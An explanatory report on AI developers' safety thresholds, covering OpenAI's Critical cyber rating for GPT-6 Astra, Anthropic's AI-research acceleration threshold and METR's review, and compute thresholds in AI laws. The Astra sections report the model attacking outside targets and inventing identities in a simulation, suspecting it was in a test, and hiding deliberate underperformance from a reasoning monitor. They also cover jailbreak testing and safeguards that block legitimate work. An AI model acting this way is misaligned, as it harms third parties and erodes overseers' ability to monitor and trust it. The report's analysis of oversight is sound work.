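OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

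The company also encrypted saved copies of Astra and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. At first, only a restricted group had access.

It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. In September, OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause, the most visible part of the slowdown, to the Hugging Face incident, so the pause might have happened without any threshold. But in August it had told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some steps did follow directly from the Critical warning. For example, OpenAI had required the new monitoring only for training and tests in which models used tools, but after August 7 it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

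### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI retired two of the tests it had relied on for the High threshold because models were scoring at or near the maximum, and replaced them with harder ones. Astra soon scored 100% on one of the replacements, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

That score came partly from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

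The strongest evidence came from trials on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. It could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours, it broke out of a widely used browser's protections, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's defenses. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

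An outside assessment by Irregular, a security company, was less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

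These results don't necessarily conflict, because the testers may have chosen different targets or given the model different amounts of time and computing power. But they show that the definition leaves a lot to judgment. OpenAI described only two expert trials in detail and did not say how many systems count as "many". A company that wanted to keep its model at High could have cited Irregular's result, but OpenAI chose the stricter level and announced on September 1 that Astra was Critical.

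### The terms of release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. Most users did not get its full cyber abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, a program for verified defenders.

When OpenAI asked Astra to write exploits that prove a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can use them too, so preventing misuse now depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks who joins. Some limits remain with Daybreak Blue, under which Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of tasks covering a wider range of cyber requests.

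For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and classifiers screened what got through. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

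OpenAI also had to guard against the model's own behavior. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident, and planted a tempting security weakness nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the weakness in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different simulation, in which Astra faced a hard cyber challenge and appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It sometimes invented identities to persuade developers to accept malicious code. An explicit ban reduced the attacks to 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the setting was fake, so it might behave differently with real targets, and the institute was still studying this. Astra also mentioned so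 often that it might be in a test that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not count low rates of misbehavior as strong evidence of good alignment.

OpenAI therefore extended its internal monitoring to customers' agents. The monitoring system can pause a task when the model seems to be acting outside its instructions, but harm can occur before the pause. It also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which became less dependable with Astra. The AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, down from nearly all with GPT-5.6 Sol.

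Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better at catching open attacks, but not at catching deliberate failure. This does not affect Astra's Critical rating, but it would make a future rating below Critical harder to trust.

### Did the threshold do its work?

The table compares the 2025 framework with OpenAI's response.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| An update before any model reached Critical | Announced a rewrite on August 18, but still used the 2025 version for Astra |
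| A halt to development until it had specified Critical safeguards and security controls | Paused some training and other work; continued the rest under tighter controls |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Isolated risky work, encrypted saved copies, monitored all use with tools, and tested alignment before internal use |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | Strengthened refusals and classifiers, limited cyber access, and monitored customers' agents |
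| Outside testing where OpenAI judged it necessary and feasible | Commissioned tests of cyber ability, alignment and resistance to jailbreaks |

OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it, and smaller training runs continued in August. Whether this broke its promise to halt is the hardest part to judge, because it depends on when Astra became a Critical model. If the halt applied only from the formal finding on September 1, OpenAI did not need to halt, because its new safeguards were in place by then. If it applied from August 7, when the company could no longer rule out Critical, some of the training that followed is hard to reconcile with the framework. The framework required extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only expected to reach Critical, but did not clearly extend the halt to them. A developer can therefore avoid a halt by building safeguards before it makes a formal finding.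 That is good practice if the safeguards are strong, but the developer also chooses when to make the finding.

OpenAI also had to devise most of its response itself, because the framework gave examples of safeguards only for High. The company had to decide how strictly to isolate its research systems, when an alarm should stop a training run, and which checks a model had to pass before staff could use it. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and a review in spring 2026, after its first High cyber models, would have been a good time to settle these questions.

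In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI described the two dangers that Critical safeguards had to address, misuse and unauthorized action by the model, and concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that this phrase was too vague because it could serve as the standard for any dangerous level of capability. OpenAI bore out that criticism by applying the same phrase to Critical that it had used for High. OpenAI published a good deal of evidence, but no result that would have required it to delay the release further.

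The threshold still served as a warning, giving OpenAI a reason to act on preliminary evidence and a public term for what it had found. It also directed attention to the model's development, because a rule about releases would have come too late. OpenAI did not cite its competitor clause in its announcements of August 7, August 18 or September 1, although other companies also had models with strong cyber abilities.

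The vagueness may have made it easier to report the result honestly. If Critical had required security that took a year to build, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to rate Astra as High instead. In practice, a Critical rating required a few weeks, some expensive engineering and restrictions on the company's most advanced users.

### Anthropic held back a model without a threshold

Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it faced a similar decision earlier in 2026. In April, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations access for defensive use. In June, it released a safer version of Mythos, which Anthropic product executive Dianne Penn described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative".

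A company can show restraint without a written trigger, because it may fear the harm, the damage to its reputation or the reaction of governments whether or not it has published a threshold. This weakens the case for crediting OpenAI's framework with the Astra delay, since OpenAI had the same reasons to be careful and had just had a serious security incident. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the slowdown in broader terms than the framework's. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment.

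But OpenAI had to compare Astra with a definition it had published 16 months earlier, so outsiders could check the evidence against the wording and ask why development had not stopped. Anthropic had no such standard for its decision in April. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would not have broken any cyber commitment in its policy. The policy also set no cyber condition for training the model or using it internally, where OpenAI made many of its changes.

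Anthropic's policy also did not specify what would have to change before a wider release. The company was therefore free to decide in June that a more conservative version was safe enough. A rival with a similar model could learn from this example that caution was possible, but not at what level of ability to start being cautious.

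## Has Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research been crossed?

Anthropic says it has met the threshold. It announced this on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, and based the conclusion on what it expected from future models. In a document dated one day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

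The research threshold concerns what happens inside Anthropic when its models help build their successors, whereas the biological and cyber thresholds concern what someone could do with a model. Anthropic applies the research threshold to AI research before other fields partly because faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

### Five wordings since 2024

| Wording | What would count as crossing |
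|---|---|
| October 2024 (version 2.0) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, or can dramatically speed up AI progress |
| March 2025 (version 2.1) | The same two abilities, now as a lower and a higher threshold |
| February 2026 (version 3.0) | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one year |
| April 2026 (version 3.1) | AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
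| July 2026 (version 3.4) | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further |

Until 2026, a model could cross the threshold by doing a particular job, which Anthropic could test by giving it a junior researcher's tasks. A model could therefore have crossed the threshold without making Anthropic's research much faster, for example if the company was short of computing power. Under the threshold used since February 2026, models could take over most junior research work while the company remained below it.

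In its April revision, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean either.

By July, Anthropic had also replaced the fixed baseline of 2018–2024. It now compares its progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress must be twice as fast as both. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic would count the threshold as met if it observed or expected such a doubling.

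### How 9 becomes 81

Anthropic considers the rate of progress doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old pace. In the policy's example, a developer normally trains with three times as much computing power each year and makes its methods three times as efficient, which together increase effective compute ninefold. Two such years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold increase in one year.

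If computing power still grows only threefold in a year, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Algorithmic progress therefore has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would need to speed up by even more than that, because they need computing power to test their ideas and AI assistance does not give them more of it. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of researchers' speed. The table applies that assumption to Anthropic's example.

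| Researchers' speed | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Effective compute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | 9 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 14 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 27 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 81 times |

Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore raise the overall pace by only about 20%, and the April clarification greatly changed how soon the threshold would be reached. Cotra thinks even a ninefold speedup may not keep progress at the doubled rate, because researchers find the easy improvements first and use them up sooner when they work faster. She roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers would now have to work about ten times as fast as they could without AI to cross the threshold. That is close to the 12-fold speedup Anthropic's staff informally report, but weighting labor and computing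 power equally is a simplification.

### Why steady progress does not count

In July, Anthropic addressed a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose good ideas had become harder to find, so that progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI tools brought it back to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but nobody would see any acceleration in the results.

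Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that the trend may well continue at the same pace if the slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting the help from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, but it acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

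The exclusion makes sense if the danger is that capabilities outpace everyone's preparations, but less sense if the danger is that people lose track of research that AI systems do for them. A company whose models did nearly all its research at the old pace would fully face the second danger without meeting the acceleration part of the threshold. It might still cross the threshold through the route based on replacing staff, but only if its models could replace every research scientist and engineer.

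### From task tests to asking the staff

Anthropic at first relied on scored research and engineering tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, says the best of these had saturated by August 2026. Anthropic had already turned to other evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, which it placed below the old entry-level threshold in February. It surveyed its staff about how they used the model and cited the results to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

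METR reviewed that argument and found it inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

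METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. By the time of its review, METR had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. An updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, repeated the criticism and took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

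Other measures of productivity have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely. In the simple model above, even a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.5.

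### "Less than 2" in public, 1.97 in private

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for its products and systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been otherwise. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come from other causes, but thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

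The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

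Both descriptions are accurate, but "less than 2" sounds like a finding that the company was below the threshold. An estimate of 1.97 cannot show which side of 2 the company was on, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that they had not. The two organizations disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

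### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on November 5 together with a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

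METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is for well-specified tasks and may not hold for messier work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

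| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR got a lower figure when it included other developers, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the index would understate what Anthropic's models can do.

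The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that including these models makes it hard to argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to the old trend, as one could argue from released models alone.

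According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. If that is right, it supports the last condition in the July wording, that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

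### Evidence that only a few people can see

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

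That reason is serious, and it would apply to almost any good evidence about this threshold, because data on how a company doubled its rate of progress could help a rival do the same. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such data secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction.

METR had some protection against being misrepresented. It could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore have made the disagreement clearer without settling it.

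Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study and would have accepted the redactions if the study depended on them. But he also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, so that legislators could read the full evidence without Anthropic having to publish it.

### Does "about twice as fast" meet the definition?

After reading METR's public report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, since its progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted material.

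The policy's two comparisons make the answer less certain. Suppose that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace, so its actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have to progress at about 2.7 times the old pace to be going twice as fast as it would without AI. That is within METR's range but well above its central estimate.

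Anthropic may not have intended such a strict reading. It requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which would be a strange condition if the doubling already excluded every other cause. On the looser reading, METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest long stretch without much help from AI was quicker than that period, its recent progress would have to be more than twice as fast as METR's baseline to count as double.

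These are differences of interpretation that better measurements could not resolve. Anthropic had revised the wording twice after February to make it clearer, but careful readers could still draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic's statements to investors about the threshold changed within 15 days. When it filed to go public on October 26, it said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings three days later. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

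The company said it based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. The filing can therefore be consistent with the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff and did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, the card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

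There is a good argument for acting on expectations, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waits for the scores will respond late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that Anthropic keeps private. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it.

Investors may welcome an announcement that Anthropic's models accelerate AI research, even though Anthropic also has to make it as a warning. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. A company gains nothing by announcing that its model could help someone make a virus, so an early announcement is weaker evidence of caution here than it would be for a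 biological threshold. The determination may still be right, and METR's findings independently support it.

### What Anthropic had to do next

Under Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold called mainly for the research, monitoring and reporting already in the company's plan. It did not by itself require the company to pause or slow anything. Some of the planned work was well advanced, as Anthropic had launched the security research by April and declared its goal for finding jailbreaks complete in October.

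The plan also includes logs of AI development, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. The logs address Anthropic's warning in the filing that, as Claude does more of the work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people find those processes hard to understand and control.

Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations that can arise once it has a "highly capable" model (one that crosses this threshold). If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that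 it often won't know enough to tell whether it is in either situation. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither promise requires a delay.

These rules are also hard to apply to the November determination, because they concern specific models and Anthropic made its determination about a trend. The promise that covers a company in the lead extends to models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". But the guarantee of outside review applies when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it and the expected models do not exist yet, Anthropic could argue that the guarantee does not yet apply to any report. In practice, METR had already reviewed the relevant section of the August report, and Anthropic had not used the distinction to avoid scrutiny.

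As of November 12, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and it promised further reports. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers had to know to look for it in a long financial document. Anthropic must publish its next Risk Report by about mid-February 2027, six months after the last one, and say in it whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

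### Was the release pause a consequence?

Anthropic announced its pause on general releases twenty days after the determination. The reason it gave was the weakness of its misuse classifiers, though the timing suggests a connection to the determination. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development.

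That aim links the pause to acceleration in a general way, since a company that develops models faster has less time to protect each one. But there is no evidence that the threshold triggered the pause. Anthropic's policy does not call for a release pause at this point, and the company could have announced one even if it had never had a research threshold.

A pause on general releases also does little to reduce the danger behind the threshold, because it only keeps new models from customers, while the acceleration comes from Anthropic's own researchers using those models internally. Anthropic did limit its staff's use of one model, which addresses the danger more directly, but the policy didn't require that either. Slowing the cycle would require limits on internal research or on the computing power available for it. Amodei has proposed limits on the pace of development for the whole industry.

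In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the first filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The pause shows that Anthropic was willing to delay releases unilaterally, but it is still untested whether Anthropic would slow its research that way too.

### OpenAI waits for a fivefold acceleration

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its help, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this if an AI agent outperformed human research scientists, or if the company produced a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it needed in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. In OpenAI's example, an advance as large as the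 one from its o1 model to o3 would take four weeks.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said the model had not reached the High threshold for self-improvement. That was several model generations before Astra, which OpenAI classified as Critical for cyberattack in September.

The High threshold is based on how much help researchers get from AI, the measure Anthropic rejected in April 2026. A company could reach High while overall progress barely changed. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup for researchers is even roughly right, Anthropic would already be well past an equivalent threshold.

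OpenAI's Critical threshold sets a much higher bar for speed than Anthropic's threshold, but it triggers a stronger response. OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. If AI made a company's progress three or four times as fast, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold, which does not by itself require a halt, but would not meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical.

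## How well have the compute thresholds in AI laws lasted?

Legislators also needed a way to decide which AI models to regulate, and most of them wrote compute thresholds into law rather than judge what a model can do. A compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the number of computing operations used to train a model. It is much easier to apply than a capability threshold, but a fixed number still goes out of date in two opposite directions.

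### How to count a training run

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. Training a large model takes so many FLOPs that laws give the totals as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

The usual estimate needs only two figures: how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model has, and how many tokens of text it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. That makes six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

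6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold and a little over a third of California's.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, because it has to choose the model's size and data in advance. The calculation takes little effort, and two people with the same figures will get the same answer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute is an indirect measure of risk, but is objective and lets a regulator act early. Compute is also somewhat related to what a model can do, since models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks.

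Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a model crosses a threshold, because many developers do not publish their training compute. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that Claude 3 Opus used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so with an error of that size, the true figure could be below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

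### The numbers and whom they reach

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26.

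Under the EU's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for models with systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The law's definition, included in California Department of Technology guidance, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to a California Legislature analysis, supporters of the bill argued that the 10^26 threshold would cover only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

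New York and Illinois used California's law, SB 53, as a model (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). An earlier version of New York's bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). New York has since adopted a $500 million revenue test (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

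| Law | Trigger | Status | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | More than 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | No released model known to be above it |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | In force | At least 33 models from 12 developers by mid-2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26; main duties above $500 million in revenue | In force | At least two models by mid-2025, probably three |
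| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Probably similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Probably similar to California's |

The counts come from Epoch AI and are minimums. Its list of models above 10^25 ends in mid-2025, and it found 22 more that it could not confidently place below that threshold. Some of the 33 models may not be on sale in the EU. Above 10^26, Epoch AI had identified Grok-3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Today's totals are certainly higher, but estimates of them depend on projections. New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, which should give the state an official count of the companies its law covers.

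### Bigger budgets push more models over the line

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs reach California's threshold, which is ten times the EU's, only about 17 months after they reach the EU's. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with roughly twice the EU's threshold. By the summer of 2025, Grok 4 had used about 50 times that threshold.

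A threshold that once covered only the largest one or two models therefore comes to include many ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030.

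Training compute has grown unevenly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies came to doubt that ever larger initial training runs were worth the money, especially after the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold. A change in training methods can therefore keep a leading developer's newest model below a threshold for a while, even as the developer's budget grows.

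Covering many models is a problem if a regulator has to look at each one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. If the unit stayed that size, the 2028 forecast would mean three to nine models per staff member. California's revenue test eases this problem because it applies to companies, so a company that trains ten large models counts only once.

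### Dangerous models can appear below it

Developers also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies that range to a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach when a legislature sets its threshold.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years |
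|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The capability would drop below the EU's threshold in about seven months at the fast end and about two years at the slow end. That range is too wide for anyone to say in advance how long a given threshold will last.

A developer can also build on an existing model. Distillation gives a small model abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so California's rule that fine-tuning counts toward the total rarely changes whether a model exceeds the threshold. The earlier version of New York's bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, however little compute it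 used.

Computation at answer time is harder to deal with because it needs no additional training. A model can reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counts answer-time computation. This computation is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

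*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring both training compute and the compute used per answer, by taking a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model that used 100 times less training compute than another and 100 times more compute per answer would get the same score. This reflects the trade-off between the two better, but it loses the main advantage of training compute, which is that a developer knows it in advance. Customers decide later how long a model may work on their problems, and their choices will differ.

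### Should the number go up or down?

No single compute threshold can for long cover both the most advanced models of the day and every model above a certain level of danger, so whether to raise or lower it depends on which of these the law is for. New dangers are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, and a law aimed at those has to raise its threshold as training budgets grow and more models pass the old one. But better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so the threshold has to fall if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger.

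The EU and California both chose to have their rules follow the frontier. The Commission is supposed to amend its threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and California reviews its definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier". A model that was at the frontier two years ago may therefore drop out of the rules even though it is just as dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because defenses can improve and older abilities may already be widely available. But for a risk such as help with biological weapons, a cheap copy of an old model could be more dangerous than the original, since many more people could train or run it without much oversight.

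California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

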